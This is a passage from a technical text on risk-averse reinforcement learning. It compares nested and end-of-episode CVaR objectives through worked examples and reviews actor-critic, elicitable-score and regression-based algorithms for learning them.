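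The last row shows a weakness of the nested measure. An event with a probability of α or more does not reduce the nested value, because the adversary can make it certain. Suppose a failure takes ten events with a probability of 0.5 each, and training reduces each probability to 0.02. The failure becomes about $10^{14}$ times rarer, but the nested value at α = 0.01 is $L$ before and after. The nested value falls only when at least one probability drops below 0.01.

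This insensitivity can distort the choice of safeguards. Suppose one plant design has three safety barriers, each of which fails with probability 0.05 once the one before it has failed, so an accident has probability 0.000125. Another design has a single barrier that fails with probability 0.001, which makes an accident eight times as likely. End-of-episode CVaR also ranks the three-barrier design as safer, assigning it $0.0125L$ and the single-barrier design $0.1L$. Nested CVaR reverses the ranking because it assigns the full $L$ to the three-barrier design and $0.1L$ to the single-barrier one.

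The nested measure allows the same factor of error for every estimate, so it is most pessimistic about a chain of moderately rare events, whose probabilities are often the best known. An advocate of nesting could reply that the three estimates may all be too low. If every failure rate could be up to 100 times its estimate, the three barriers might fail every time, while the single barrier would fail at most one time in ten. But a hundred trials would expose any large error in an estimate of 0.05, whereas confirming a rate of 0.001 takes many thousands.

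### One unlikely event at any step

In a single-step failure, one event is enough. Suppose it has probability $p$, below α, at each of $T$ steps, and the episode ends when it happens. With $t$ steps left, the nested value satisfies

$$V_t=\frac p\alpha\,L+\Big(1-\frac p\alpha\Big)V_{t-1},\qquad V_0=0.$$

The gap between $V_t$ and $L$ therefore shrinks by a factor of $1-p/\alpha$ with each additional step. For the whole episode, the two measures are

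$$\text{nested: } L\Big(1-\big(1-\tfrac p\alpha\big)^T\Big),\qquad \text{end-of-episode: } L\,\min\Big(1,\frac{1-(1-p)^T}{\alpha}\Big).$$

With α = 0.01 and $T$ = 1000, they give:

| Failure chance per step | Failure chance per episode | End-of-episode CVaR | Nested CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 0.0010 | 0.100 L | 0.095 L |
| 0.00001 | 0.0100 | 0.995 L | 0.632 L |
| 0.00002 | 0.0198 | L | 0.865 L |
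| 0.00005 | 0.0488 | L | 0.993 L |
| 0.0001 | 0.0952 | L | 0.99996 L |

Nested CVaR is the less cautious measure in every row, and the same is true for any $p$ below α and any number of steps. The function $1-(1-x)^T$ is concave and equals 0 at $x=0$, so its value at $p$ is at least α times its value at $p/\alpha$. The nested value is still at least $1-1/e$, or about 63%, of the end-of-episode value, and it comes closest to that limit when the failure chance per episode is about α.

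An adversary whose budget renews at every step can do less damage than one whose budget covers the whole episode. At $p$ = 0.00001, the nested adversary can raise the chance of failure at each step to 0.001, which leaves a 37% chance of surviving 1000 steps. The end-of-episode adversary instead multiplies the probability of every failing run by 100, however late the failure comes. For runs that reach the last step, this raises the chance of failing there from 0.00001 to about 0.17. The nested adversary cannot raise it that far, because it can multiply the chance of failure at any step by at most 100.

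The end-of-episode measure is also insensitive to some changes in the failure rate. If training reduces the failure chance per step from 0.00005 to 0.00002, the system fails in 2% of episodes instead of 5%. The end-of-episode CVaR is $L$ both times, because the worst 1% of episodes are still all failures. The nested value falls from $0.993L$ to $0.865L$. Early in training, when failures are still common, the nested objective can therefore reward progress that leaves the end-of-episode objective unchanged.

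The advantage shrinks quickly as failures become more common. Halving the failure chance per step from 0.0001 lowers the nested value by less than 1%. A designer can also make the end-of-episode objective respond by using Greenberg and colleagues' schedule, which lowers α during training.

The results change if the system keeps running after a failure and can lose $L$ again. The losses at different steps are then independent, so their nested values add up to $TLp/\alpha$. At $p = 0.0001$ this is $10L$, while the end-of-episode CVaR is only about $1.5L$, because few episodes contain more than one or two failures. People who build simulators often decide whether an accident ends the episode based on convenience, but here that choice determines which objective is more cautious.

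### How far apart the two measures can be

Applying a risk measure repeatedly does not always make it more cautious, although many practitioners expect it to. Iancu, Petrik and Subramanian (2011) encountered this expectation in conversations with managers and disproved it with a small example in *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures*. The simplest version of the example has two steps with four equally likely branches each, α = 0.75, and a loss that is always 0 or 1.

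- Under prospect X, two of the first-step branches always lead to the loss and the other two lead to it half the time. The overall probability is 0.75. The end-of-episode CVaR is 1 and the nested CVaR is 8/9.
- Under prospect Y, three of the first-step branches lead to the loss three times in four and the last never does. The overall probability is 0.5625. The end-of-episode CVaR is 0.75 and the nested CVaR is 1.

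Neither measure is therefore an upper bound for the other, and nested CVaR gives the higher risk to the less likely loss.

Iancu and colleagues also worked out how far the nested value can exceed the end-of-episode value. If step $t$ uses level $\alpha_t$ and losses are never negative, then

$$\text{nested CVaR}\ \le\ \max\Big(1,\frac{\alpha}{\alpha_1\alpha_2\cdots\alpha_T}\Big)\times\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z),$$

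and no smaller factor works for every loss. With the same level at each step, the factor is $1/\alpha^{T-1}$. A failure that takes three events with a probability of 0.01 each attains it, since its nested value is $100^2$ = 10,000 times its end-of-episode value.

The formula follows from the earlier bound by the end-of-episode CVaR at the product of the step levels, which Pichler and Schlotter credit to Xin and Shapiro's *Bounds for nested law invariant coherent risk measures* (2012). This is because reducing the tail by some factor can raise the average of non-negative losses within it by at most the same factor. The limit has no practical use for long episodes, because with 1000 steps at α = 0.01 the factor is $10^{1998}$.

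A rough bound in the other direction is that, for non-negative losses, the nested value is at least $\alpha$ times the end-of-episode CVaR. This holds because CVaR is never below the mean at any step, so the nested value is at least the mean, and the end-of-episode CVaR is at most $1/\alpha$ times the mean. Iancu and colleagues found that exact factors for this direction are much harder to compute. They give a formula for two-step trees with equally likely branches and, for longer episodes, an algorithm whose running time grows very quickly with the number of steps.

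Some designers will want a nested objective that is never less cautious than a given end-of-episode CVaR. Iancu and colleagues identify the mildest coherent nested objective with this property. It applies CVaR at the original level α at the start, then uses the worst case in every situation that the process reaches with probability $1-\alpha$ or less, and a CVaR in all others. At α = 0.01, almost every situation after the first few uncertain steps has a probability below 0.99, so the objective there depends only on the worst possible continuation.

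This severity comes from the dual form. The end-of-episode adversary has a single budget for the whole tree, so it can put nearly all the probability on branches far from a given situation and the small remainder entirely on the worst outcome that can follow that situation. Under the adversary's distribution, the worst outcome is then certain once the situation is reached. A nested measure has to allow for the most extreme distortion in each situation separately, because it can't represent the constraint that the adversary cannot impose all of them at once.

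Rigter objects to worst-case objectives in general because they may sacrifice performance in the vast majority of cases to improve a highly unlikely one. Someone who chose CVaR instead of the worst case to avoid that problem would face it again from the second step onwards if they required the guarantee. The result also means that nested CVaR at an ordinary level will be less cautious than the end-of-episode measure for some patterns of events.

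### A remote loss and a walk along an edge

Gagne and Dayan's extended tree is an extreme case of a multi-step failure. The nested agent at α = 0.1 accepts a certain loss of 4 to avoid a loss of 5 that occurs only after four events with a probability of 0.1 each. The result is sensitive to α because all four probabilities equal it exactly. For α of 0.1 or more, the nested value of going right, and then right again if the choice arises, is $5r^4-2(1-r)$, where $r=0.1/\alpha$ and 2 is the gain if the first event does not happen. The value is 5 at α = 0.1, 3.2 at α = 0.11 and −0.7 at α = 0.2. The agent stops accepting the certain loss once α exceeds about 0.105. An agent that uses end-of-episode CVaR accepts it only when α is below 0.000125, the level at which the loss of 5 makes up four-fifths of the tail.

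The two agents thus behave alike at α levels that differ by a factor of more than 800, and α = 0.1 corresponds to very different degrees of caution in the two objectives. Comparing them at equal α is a poor way to judge which objective is better, because part of any difference in behaviour comes from this gap in caution. It would be fairer to tune each objective's α separately and compare the resulting policies on the same measure of harm.

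In Gagne and Dayan's grid at α = 0.18, only the nested agent quits from the start. A fall from the top row takes several slips, so it is also a multi-step failure. With one budget for the whole episode, the adversary can multiply the probability of a fall by at most 1/0.18, or about 5.6. The nested adversary can apply that factor to each slip, so if a fall takes three slips, it can multiply the probability by up to about 170.

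In the grid, precommitted, re-applied and nested CVaR lead to distinct behaviour only at intermediate levels of α. Gagne and Dayan report that the three agents behave more alike at lower and higher α, either quitting from the start or heading for the goal from every square. They also fitted a CVaR model to data from 792 people who had performed a simple task with two successive choices, and the three forms gave equivalent results. These findings suggest that the choice of form matters most when a severe loss lies several uncertain steps away and the designer has chosen a moderate level of caution. However, they come from small constructed problems, so they cannot show how often real systems are in that position.

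### Losses that build up gradually

Many systems fail through an accumulation of small disturbances, without any distinct unlikely event. A drone can drift off course through thousands of small gusts, or a hedge can lose value through many small pricing errors. The nested value of such losses depends heavily on how finely the designer divides time into steps.

As Cherrat and colleagues' hedge showed, the nested CVaR of such noise grows with the square root of the number of steps. To see why, divide a normally distributed total error with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$ into $n$ equal independent steps, each with standard deviation $\sigma/\sqrt n$. At α = 0.05, the CVaR of a normal variable is 2.06 standard deviations, so each step contributes $2.06\,\sigma/\sqrt n$. The steps are independent, so their contributions add up:

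$$n\times\frac{2.06\,\sigma}{\sqrt n}=2.06\,\sigma\sqrt n .$$

| Number of steps | End-of-episode CVaR | Nested CVaR | Entropic measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.06σ | 2.06σ | θσ²/2 |
| 4 | 2.06σ | 4.13σ | θσ²/2 |
| 25 | 2.06σ | 10.3σ | θσ²/2 |
| 100 | 2.06σ | 20.6σ | θσ²/2 |

An end-of-episode CVaR would reach the 100-step value of 20.6σ only if α, the share of episodes it averages over, were below $10^{-93}$. The entropic measure does not grow with the number of steps, because each of the $n$ steps contributes $\theta\sigma^2/(2n)$, which always adds up to $\theta\sigma^2/2$.

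Now suppose the system fails, at a loss of $L$, if the total error exceeds 5σ. The probability of failure is about 0.0000003, and the end-of-episode CVaR at α = 0.05 is about 0.000006 L. The nested value is the same if the episode is one step, but rises to $L$ if there are ten. The worst 5% of errors at each step are at least 1.645 standard deviations of that step, or 0.52σ. Ten of them add up to at least 5.2σ, so an adversary that confines each step to its worst 5% makes failure certain.

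The time step has much less effect on single-step failures. For a system that suffers a sudden failure in about 1% of episodes, with α = 0.01, the nested value is 0.995 L if the episode is one step, 0.651 L if it is ten steps, and 0.632 L if it is a thousand. Finer steps hardly change it. The chance of a sudden failure per step shrinks in proportion to the step's length, so the adversary's total influence stays roughly the same. By contrast, the standard deviation of the noise per step shrinks only with the square root of the step's length.

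Shortening the time step changes how the objective weighs different kinds of failure against each other, as well as its overall level of caution. Moving from one control decision per second to a hundred multiplies the nested value of accumulated noise by ten, while the nested value of a sudden failure stays about the same. The optimal policy may then reduce drift by allowing a higher risk of sudden failure, even though the physical system has not changed.

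Replacing CVaR with another law-invariant coherent measure does not make the nested value independent of timing, because only the mean and the worst case stay law-invariant when nested, as *Time consistency of dynamic risk measures* (2012) proves for finite trees. But some users may want timing to count. In *Risk aversion in multistage stochastic programming*, Homem-de-Mello and Pagnoncelli (2015) argue that a portfolio manager may consider an investment with many ups and downs much riskier than one with constant returns, even if the final wealth has the same distribution. This is a good reason to penalise fluctuations that do harm, for example because investors withdraw their money after a bad quarter. It supports a measure that depends on the interim losses themselves, but not one that depends on how often a computer updates its estimates.

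### Adjusting the levels, the measure or the steps

The simplest adjustment is to use a larger α at each step. Iancu and colleagues prove that nested CVaR never exceeds the end-of-episode CVaR at level α if the product of the step levels is at least α. For two steps and a small α, they find that the closest nested CVaR approximation from below uses $\sqrt\alpha$ at each step. To approximate a level of 0.01, a designer would use 0.1 at both steps.

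This rule prevents exaggeration for every kind of loss, but in long episodes it also removes nearly all the extra weight on rare failures. With 1000 steps, each level has to be $0.01^{1/1000}$, or about 0.995, at which CVaR is almost the plain mean. The nested value of a sudden failure with a chance of 0.00001 per step drops from 0.632 L to 0.010 L, which is within half a percent of its expected loss.

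One can instead choose the step level so that the nested value of noise matches its end-of-episode CVaR. For 100 steps and an end-of-episode level of 0.05, this requires a CVaR of 0.206 standard deviations at each step, which corresponds to a step level of about 0.89. But if the system also has a 0.0001 chance of a sudden failure at each step, the nested value of that failure is 0.011 L, while its end-of-episode CVaR is 0.199 L. No single step level can match both kinds of loss, because nesting inflates noise in proportion to the square root of the number of steps but does not inflate sudden failures.

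Levels can also differ between steps. The results on upper bounds require more caution at later steps than at the start, while Homem-de-Mello and Pagnoncelli give the example of a decision-maker who is more averse to risk in the early stages than in the distant future. The right choice depends on whether the designer wants a guarantee relative to an end-of-episode measure or has a preference about when risks arise.

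Another adjustment is to blend CVaR with the mean at every step:

$$\rho(Z)=(1-\lambda)\,\mathbb E[Z]+\lambda\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(Z),\qquad 0<\lambda<1.$$

The adversary can then raise the probability of a bad branch from $p$ to at most $(1-\lambda)p+\lambda\min(1,p/\alpha)$. With λ = 0.1 and α = 0.01, it can multiply the probability of an event at or below α by at most 10.9 instead of 100. An event with probability above α no longer counts as certain, so reducing its probability always lowers the nested value.

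With the blend, each barrier that fails with probability 0.05 contributes a factor of 0.145, so the three together have a value of 0.0030 L. The single barrier has a value of 0.011 L, so the blend again ranks the safer three-barrier design first. Using a larger α without blending would not do this. Nested CVaR at α = 0.092 also counts rare events about 10.9 times, but it assigns 0.16 L to the three barriers and still ranks the single barrier first.

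The blend's value also falls more when frequent single-step failures become less common. When the chance per step drops from 0.00005 to 0.00002 over 1000 steps, the blend falls from 0.42 L to 0.20 L, while pure nested CVaR falls from 0.993 L to 0.865 L. However, the blend penalizes the rarest failures less and adds a second parameter to choose. It also does not solve the problem of step length. With λ = 0.1, the value of mean-zero noise is a tenth of what it is under pure nested CVaR, but it still grows with the square root of the number of steps.

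Homem-de-Mello and Pagnoncelli favour a more drastic change, the expected conditional risk measure. In a multi-step failure, it inflates the probability of only the last event. The table compares the options, in multiples of $L$, for an episode of 1000 steps with α = 0.01.

| Objective | Sudden failure, 0.00001 per step | Three events of 0.01 | Three barriers of 0.05 | One barrier of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
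| End-of-episode CVaR | 0.995 | 0.0001 | 0.0125 | 0.1 |
| Nested CVaR | 0.632 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| Nested CVaR, level 0.995 per step | 0.010 | 0.000001 | 0.00013 | 0.001 |
| Nested blend, λ = 0.1 | 0.103 | 0.0013 | 0.0030 | 0.011 |
| Expected conditional CVaR | 0.995 | 0.0001 | 0.0025 | 0.1 |

The expected version comes close to the end-of-episode measure in this table, but it has two serious faults. It gives a loss no extra weight if an earlier event has already made that loss certain, as the engine fault showed. It can also exceed the largest possible loss. For a sudden failure that ends the episode and has a 0.00005 chance of occurring at each step, it gives 4.9 L, because it adds up inflated chances of failures that cannot occur together.

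The remaining option is to keep nested CVaR but define its steps by the real decisions. A drone's motors may adjust a hundred times a second while its route changes only every ten seconds. If the designer applies the risk measure once per choice of route, all the noise between consecutive choices counts as a single draw. For independent normal noise, this lowers the nested value by a factor of $\sqrt{1000}$, about 32. Leaving out the steps in between loses little, because the main argument for nesting applies only at points where a new choice is possible.

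Defining steps this way works best when decisions come at fixed, widely spaced times. It helps less with a system that reconsiders its plan at every moment. Over a very long series of steps, even well-chosen ones, nested CVaR can still approach the value of the worst possible path.

The policy should not control where one step ends and the next begins. On the icy pass at α = 0.1, if the driver can wait for the gritting lorry at a loss of 20, the nested value is 20 when she checks for ice and 10 when she does not. A policy that can switch off its ice sensor would therefore improve its score by doing so. Under end-of-episode CVaR it would gain nothing, because a precommitted policy can always ignore a reading.

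## Learning a policy under a nested objective

Under a nested objective, the best action depends only on the current state and the time left, so the policy doesn't need a record of past losses. Learning is still harder than when minimizing the mean loss, because in every state the algorithm has to estimate a tail average from the few transitions it has seen there, and the values it averages are also estimates, of the risk in later steps.

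### One backward update

Learning algorithms usually store a value for each combination of state and action. Let $Q_t(x,a)$ be the nested risk of taking action $a$ in state $x$ at time $t$ and choosing the best actions afterwards. The risk-averse Bellman equation is

$$Q_t(x,a)=\rho\big(C+\gamma V_{t+1}(x')\mid x,a\big),\qquad V_t(x)=\min_a Q_t(x,a),$$

where $C$ is the cost of the step, which may be random.

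In this example, a pump is either good or worn at the start of each week. A good pump that runs for a week becomes worn with probability 0.05. A worn pump that runs for a week breaks with probability 0.02, which ends the episode with a loss of 100. Servicing the pump instead of running it incurs a loss of 3 and leaves it good.

In the last week, running a worn pump has a mean loss of 2 but a CVaR of 20 at α = 0.1. Servicing is therefore the better choice under CVaR, and the worn state has a value of 3. The good state has a value of 0. One update backwards, without discounting, gives the values for the week before:

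| State | Action | Loss plus later value (probability) | $Q$ at α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Run | 0 (0.95), 3 (0.05) | 1.5 |
| Good | Service | 3 (1) | 3 |
| Worn | Run | 3 (0.98), 100 (0.02) | 22.4 |
| Worn | Service | 3 (1) | 3 |

In the third row, a break has probability 0.02 and makes up a fifth of the tail, so the value is 0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 3 = 22.4. The new state values are 1.5 and 3, and the best policy is to run a good pump and service a worn one.

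### Why one observation is not enough

This calculation used the true probabilities, which ordinary Q-learning doesn't need. Each time it observes a transition, it moves $Q(x,a)$ slightly towards the target $C+\gamma V(x')$, and over many visits the targets average to the correct mean.

The same procedure fails for CVaR, because the CVaR of a single observation is just that observation. When a worn pump runs, the target is 3 98% of the time and 100 otherwise, so the targets average to the mean, 4.94, instead of the CVaR, 22.4. In *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation*, Ruszczyński and Zhang (2025) attribute the difficulty to the fact that risk depends nonlinearly on the probabilities.

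Using several observations from the same state improves the estimate. With ten observations, the worst tenth is the single largest, which has an expected value of 20.7. With a hundred, the expected estimate is almost exactly 22.4. Small samples tend to understate the risk, and the estimate is never too high on average, because the reserve that best fits a sample performs at least as well on that sample as the truly best reserve.

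In a system with continuous states, the same state hardly ever recurs, so the algorithm needs a simulator it can restart from a chosen point. It also needs the values of the states that follow, and estimating them requires further simulations. A thousand branches at each of ten steps would produce $10^{30}$ paths.

### Simulations inside the simulation

Coache and Jaimungal keep one layer of inner simulation and replace the deeper layers with a neural network. Their actor-critic algorithm alternates between training a critic network, which estimates the value of each state under the current policy, and an actor network, which chooses the actions.

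To train the critic, the algorithm simulates complete episodes and then draws $M$ more transitions from each state in them. For nested CVaR, the target for each state is the average of the worst $\alpha M$ values of $C+V_{t+1}(x')$, where $V_{t+1}$ is the critic's estimate. The algorithm then adjusts the critic's parameters to reduce the squared difference between the critic's output and this target.

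The actor reduces the risk at each visited state, using the gradient

$$\frac1\alpha\,\mathbb E\Big[\big(C+V_{t+1}(x')-w\big)^+\,\nabla_\phi\log\pi_\phi(a\mid x)\Big],$$

where $w$ is the value-at-risk of $C+V_{t+1}(x')$ in that state. This is the end-of-episode gradient with the loss of the whole episode replaced by one step's cost plus the later risk. The exact gradient has another term, for the policy's effect on later values, but it drops out because the actor's update holds the critic fixed.

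The method works for convex measures in general. One example subtracts $\beta\,\mathbb E[\xi\log\xi]$ from the adversary's expected loss to penalize large distortions of the probabilities. With β = 0 this is CVaR, and as β grows it approaches the mean. Without the cap of $1/\alpha$ on ξ, it would be the entropic measure with θ = 1/β.

Coache and Jaimungal test an agent that trades an asset over five periods. The asset's price tends to return to 1. The agent may hold up to 5 units, long or short, and pays a penalty for any that remain at the end. When trained on the mean, the agent trades on small departures from 1, while with nested CVaR at α = 0.2 it waits for larger ones. In 30,000 simulated episodes, the agent trained with nested CVaR had less variable final wealth and fewer large losses.

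In another test, a rover makes nine moves beside a cliff. Each move carries a penalty of 1 plus the square of the sideways distance, and stepping over the edge adds another 100. The more risk-averse the objective, the further from the edge the rover travels. But falls are not very rare in this test. The rover's moves have a standard deviation of 1.5, so even if it aims for a point 3 units from the edge, it goes over 2.3% of the time.

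Inner simulation takes a lot of compute. Each update used 300 episodes and 1000 inner transitions per state, or 1.5 million inner transitions in the five-period trading problem. Training could take up to 24 hours, although the networks had only 16 nodes per layer. The method also requires a simulator, because a real market can't be rerun a thousand times from the same moment.

### A score that the risk minimises

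Some statistics can be learned from one observation per visit. The mean minimises the average squared error, and a quantile minimises an average error that weights overestimates and underestimates differently. A statistic is elicitable if it is the only value that minimises the average of some score like these. An algorithm can then reduce the score one observation at a time, and the sampling errors in its updates average out.

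CVaR is not elicitable by itself, but value-at-risk and CVaR are elicitable as a pair. Coache and colleagues use this fact to remove the inner simulation. Let $y=C+V_{t+1}(x')$ be the observed target, $w$ the estimate of its value-at-risk and $v$ the estimate of its CVaR. If all losses lie between $-K$ and $K$, their score, rearranged for the tail fraction α, is

$$S(w,v;y)=\log\frac{v+K}{y+K}+\frac{1}{v+K}\Big(w+\frac{(y-w)^+}{\alpha}-v\Big).$$

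The bracket contains Rockafellar and Uryasev's reserve formula. For any $v$, the best $w$ is therefore the value-at-risk, which makes the average of the first two terms in the bracket equal to the true CVaR, $m$. Apart from constants, this leaves $\log(v+K)+(m-v)/(v+K)$, which is smallest at $v=m$. For the worn pump, the minimum is at $w=3$ and $v=22.4$, even though each visit supplies only a single target of 3 or 100.

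The critic has two networks. One outputs $w$, and the other outputs $v-w$, which the design forces to be non-negative because CVaR is never below value-at-risk. The target $y$ uses an older copy of the critic so that it does not shift with every update. The actor follows the same gradient as before, using the critic's $w$. Only about a fraction $\alpha$ of transitions exceed $w$ and contribute to that gradient, so Coache and colleagues make the actor's batches $1/\alpha$ times larger.

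In the trading problem, this method learned a policy similar to the one from nested simulation in about half the time, though Coache and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was not exhaustive. The two policies differed at extreme prices. The researchers attribute this to the small number of training episodes with large price changes, where a tail objective matters most.

They also trained agents to divide their wealth among three assets over twelve periods. The assets had expected returns of 3%, 6% and 9% a year and volatilities of 6%, 12% and 18%. Agents with little risk aversion preferred the asset with the highest return, and as α fell they moved towards the least volatile one.

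When prices tended to return to a long-run level, greater caution did little to reduce the worst losses, because the agent had to put all its wealth into risky assets. Adding a risk-free asset solved the problem. The researchers also fitted a price model to fifteen months of data on eight US shares, and the cautious agent chose the more stable ones. Such a short record is unlikely to contain many rare crashes, so the test is weak evidence of how the agent would perform in one.

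### Learning from stored transitions

Both algorithms discard their data after each policy change because their updates require data from the current policy. Off-policy algorithms reuse old transitions, so a rare failure can contribute to many updates. *Actor-Critic Algorithm for Dynamic Expectile and CVaR* (Luo and Delage, 2026) presents an off-policy algorithm for these two risk measures.

The expectile is the only coherent measure that is elicitable by itself. For losses, it is the number $v$ that minimises

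$$(1-\beta)\,\mathbb E\big[((y-v)^+)^2\big]+\beta\,\mathbb E\big[((v-y)^+)^2\big],\qquad 0<\beta\le\tfrac12 .$$

Here β is the weight on outcomes better than $v$ (it is unrelated to the penalty above). At β = 0.5 the expectile is the mean, and as β approaches 0 it approaches the worst case. The update for one transition is

$$Q\leftarrow Q+2\zeta\big[(1-\beta)(y-Q)^+-\beta\,(Q-y)^+\big],$$

where ζ is the learning rate. At β = 0.05, an unexpectedly high loss moves the estimate 19 times as far as an equally large pleasant surprise. The estimate for running the worn pump settles at 30.1.

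For CVaR, Luo and Delage avoid the joint score, which is not convex and which they expect to be unstable. In that score, for example, the factor $1/(v+K)$ makes the speed at which $w$ learns depend on the current $v$. They use two separate updates instead:

$$w\leftarrow w+\zeta_w\big(\mathbf 1\{y>w\}-\alpha\big),\qquad
v\leftarrow v+\zeta_v\Big(w+\frac{(y-w)^+}{\alpha}-v\Big).$$

The indicator $\mathbf 1\{y>w\}$ is 1 if the target $y$ exceeds $w$ and 0 otherwise, so $w$ stops drifting when a fraction α of targets lie above it. The learning rate $\zeta_w$ is much larger than $\zeta_v$, which lets $w$ settle before $v$. Luo and Delage prove that the estimates converge for a finite table of states and actions, provided the learning rates are suitable and the estimates stay bounded.

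The worn pump shows how noisy the second update is. With $w=3$, the update moves $v$ towards 3 after an ordinary week and towards 3 + 97/0.1 = 973 after a break, which is almost ten times the largest possible loss. These targets average 22.4, but their standard deviation is 136, compared with 13.6 for the targets used to learn the mean. The algorithm therefore needs about a hundred times as many visits to estimate the CVaR as accurately as the mean.

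The exact gradient gives later states weights that depend on the adversary's distortions, which are hard to compute. Luo and Delage leave these weights out and update the actor to lower $\sum_a\pi_\phi(a\mid x)\,Q(x,a)$ at states from the stored data, holding $Q$ fixed. They prove that this still leads to an optimal policy in the finite tabular case if the values are exact, the learning rate is small enough and every state has positive weight in the update.

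Some policy is optimal in all states at once, so the states can be given any relative weights as long as each weight is positive. Giving every state some weight also corrects a fault of training only on the value at the start, which can ignore wasteful behaviour outside the tail. The proof does not cover a network too small to represent the best action everywhere. Such a network has to compromise between states, and the state weights affect where it performs worse.

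Luo and Delage also average over the policy's random choices before applying the risk measure, so that exploration does not count as a risk. Suppose a policy has a 0.01 probability of picking an action that always loses 100, and otherwise loses nothing. Averaging over the choice gives 1, while including it in the CVaR at α = 0.1 gives 10. The two methods give the same result if the policy always picks the same action in a given state. If the finished system still chooses at random, averaging understates the danger of its unlikely choices.

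They compared the algorithms on four problems:

| Problem | What a cautious policy should avoid | Level for expectile, CVaR | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | A short path through a square with a very variable reward | 0.05, 0.1 | Both versions found the safe path |
| Cliff walk | Rows from which the agent may slide towards a cliff, at a loss of 100 | 0.05, 0.1 | Both versions found the safe path |
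| Lunar lander | The right half of the area, where every step adds random noise | 0.3, 0.9 | Expectile beat the risk-neutral method on the worst fifth of episodes; CVaR was cautious but had slightly lower returns |
| Inverted pendulum | Positions to the right of centre, where every step adds noise | 0.4, 0.9 | Both versions spent more time in the quiet region |

The elicitable method of Coache and colleagues generally performed poorly in these tests. Luo and Delage suggest that its policy gradient suffers because it relies on quantities from an imperfect critic. The developers of a competing method ran this comparison, and some episodes were far longer than the five to twenty-four periods for which Coache and colleagues had reported good results. The comparison is therefore weak evidence against the elicitable method on short problems.

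None of the four problems tests rare failures. In the lander problem, the noise arrives at every step in the right half, and α = 0.9 lets the adversary multiply the probability of a sudden failure by at most 1.11. This α still produces caution because the noise accumulates. The noise has a CVaR of about 0.56 per step, or nearly 280 over a full 500-step episode before discounting. Luo and Delage estimated the worst fifth from 15 evaluation episodes, and a failure that occurs in 1 in 100 episodes would usually be absent from a sample that small.

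They also found that performance fell in the lander and pendulum problems when they set either level too low. They suggest that strong risk aversion discourages exploration while the estimates are still uncertain. If so, designers who most want protection from rare disasters will have the most trouble training for it.

### Risk measures that suit small samples

Ruszczyński and Zhang use a one-step risk measure that can be estimated from a small batch. They draw $N$ possible next states, apply a coherent measure to the batch, and define the risk as the expected result. Each batch therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the risk by definition, even for $N=2$. Their main example is the expected maximum of $N$ draws.

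For a loss of $L$ with probability $p$, the expected maximum of $N$ draws is $L\big(1-(1-p)^N\big)$. When $p$ is small, this is about $NpL$, much like CVaR at α = 1/N. Unlike CVaR, it still changes with $p$ when failures are common. If the probability of failure falls from 0.3 to 0.2, the expected maximum of ten draws falls from 0.97 L to 0.89 L, while CVaR at α = 0.1 stays at $L$. The simulator must supply $N$ next states from the same point, but $N$ can be as small as two, rather than a thousand.

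A table of values is impossible when there are too many states, so Ruszczyński and Zhang describe each pair of state and action by $d$ features, non-negative numbers $\varphi_j(x,a)$ that sum to 1. Their multipattern assumption is that the risk of the next step is a weighted sum,

$$\sum_{j=1}^d\varphi_j(x,a)\,\rho_j(V_{t+1}),$$

of $d$ unknown coherent measures $\rho_j$, the risk patterns, which are the same for all states. If the costs have the same linear form, $Q$ is a linear function of the features and the algorithm can fit it by regression. After each episode, it works backwards from the last step, regressing each cost plus the risk of the stored batch on the features.

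The algorithm then subtracts a bonus from $Q$ for combinations of features it has rarely seen. This makes unfamiliar actions look safer than they would from the data alone, so the algorithm tries them. This is a sensible way to discover risks in a simulator, but a system that learns while operating should instead add a margin to $Q$ for these combinations.

In one test, the algorithm learned to assign eight workers to eight jobs that arrive in sequence, a problem with a known best risk-neutral solution. It trained on 5000 episodes with a batch size of 1, which reduces the risk measure to the mean. A variant that recalculated the best action for each stored batch only 1% of the time, and otherwise reused the previous answer, performed comparably in about half the training time. This supports the shortcut but doesn't test it under risk aversion, which would require a larger batch.

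An almost ordinary Q-learning method can also learn nested CVaR from single transitions. Ruszczyński and Zhang point out that the reserve $w$ can be treated as part of the action. The observed target for the pair $(a,w)$ is then $w+(y-w)^+/\alpha$, whose average is correct for that pair, and the algorithm minimises over actions and reserves together.

Yu and Shen's deep Q-learning uses a similar device for expected conditional risk measures. The algorithm chooses a reserve $w$ one step in advance and carries it in the state. At the next step it charges $w+(C-w)^+/\alpha$ and adds the later value without any distortion:

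$$\text{target}=w+\frac{(C-w)^+}{\alpha}+\gamma\min_{a',w''}Q(x',w',a',w''),$$

where $w'$ is the reserve chosen for the following step. Only the immediate cost is divided by α, whereas nested CVaR also divides the part of the later value that exceeds the reserve. The targets are therefore less noisy, and errors in later values count only in proportion to their ordinary probabilities. This makes learning easier, but for the same reason the objective gives the engine fault no extra weight.

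### How much data the tail requires

Ruszczyński and Zhang measure learning by regret, the total amount by which the nested risk of the policies used in training exceeds that of the best policy. After $K$ episodes of $H$ steps, with $N\ge2$ and high probability, their bound grows as

$$d^{3/2}H\,N^{H-1}\sqrt K,$$

apart from logarithms. The dependence on $K$ is the usual one, and the average regret per episode falls as $1/\sqrt K$. The power of $N$ is the cost of nesting. It arises because the batch measure can be up to $N$ times the mean of a non-negative loss, and this factor applies again at every step.

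Before simplification, the factor is $1+N+\dots+N^{H-1}$. For $H=8$ steps, it is 8 when $N=1$, 255 when $N=2$ and about 11 million when $N=10$. Under this bound, guaranteeing the same average regret as in the risk-neutral case takes about a thousand times as many episodes when $N=2$ and about $2\times10^{12}$ times as many when $N=10$. For a batch version of CVaR, the smaller of $N$ and $1/\alpha$ replaces $N$ in this factor.

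Many problems will be easier than the upper bound implies, but Ruszczyński and Zhang note that exponential growth with the number of steps is unavoidable in general, citing a lower bound that other researchers proved for the entropic measure. A simple example shows why this is so for nested CVaR.

Suppose a state can be reached only through $k$ events with a probability of α each. In one simulator it leads to no loss, and in another it always leads to a loss of $L$. The nested values at the start are 0 and $L$, but the simulators behave identically until an episode reaches that state, so an algorithm that learns only from ordinary episodes can't tell them apart before then. Reaching it takes about $1/\alpha^k$ episodes on average, which is 1000 for three events at α = 0.1 and a million at α = 0.01. If every reachable state instead has at least a 1 in 500 chance of occurring in an episode,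 a few thousand episodes will usually include any given one.

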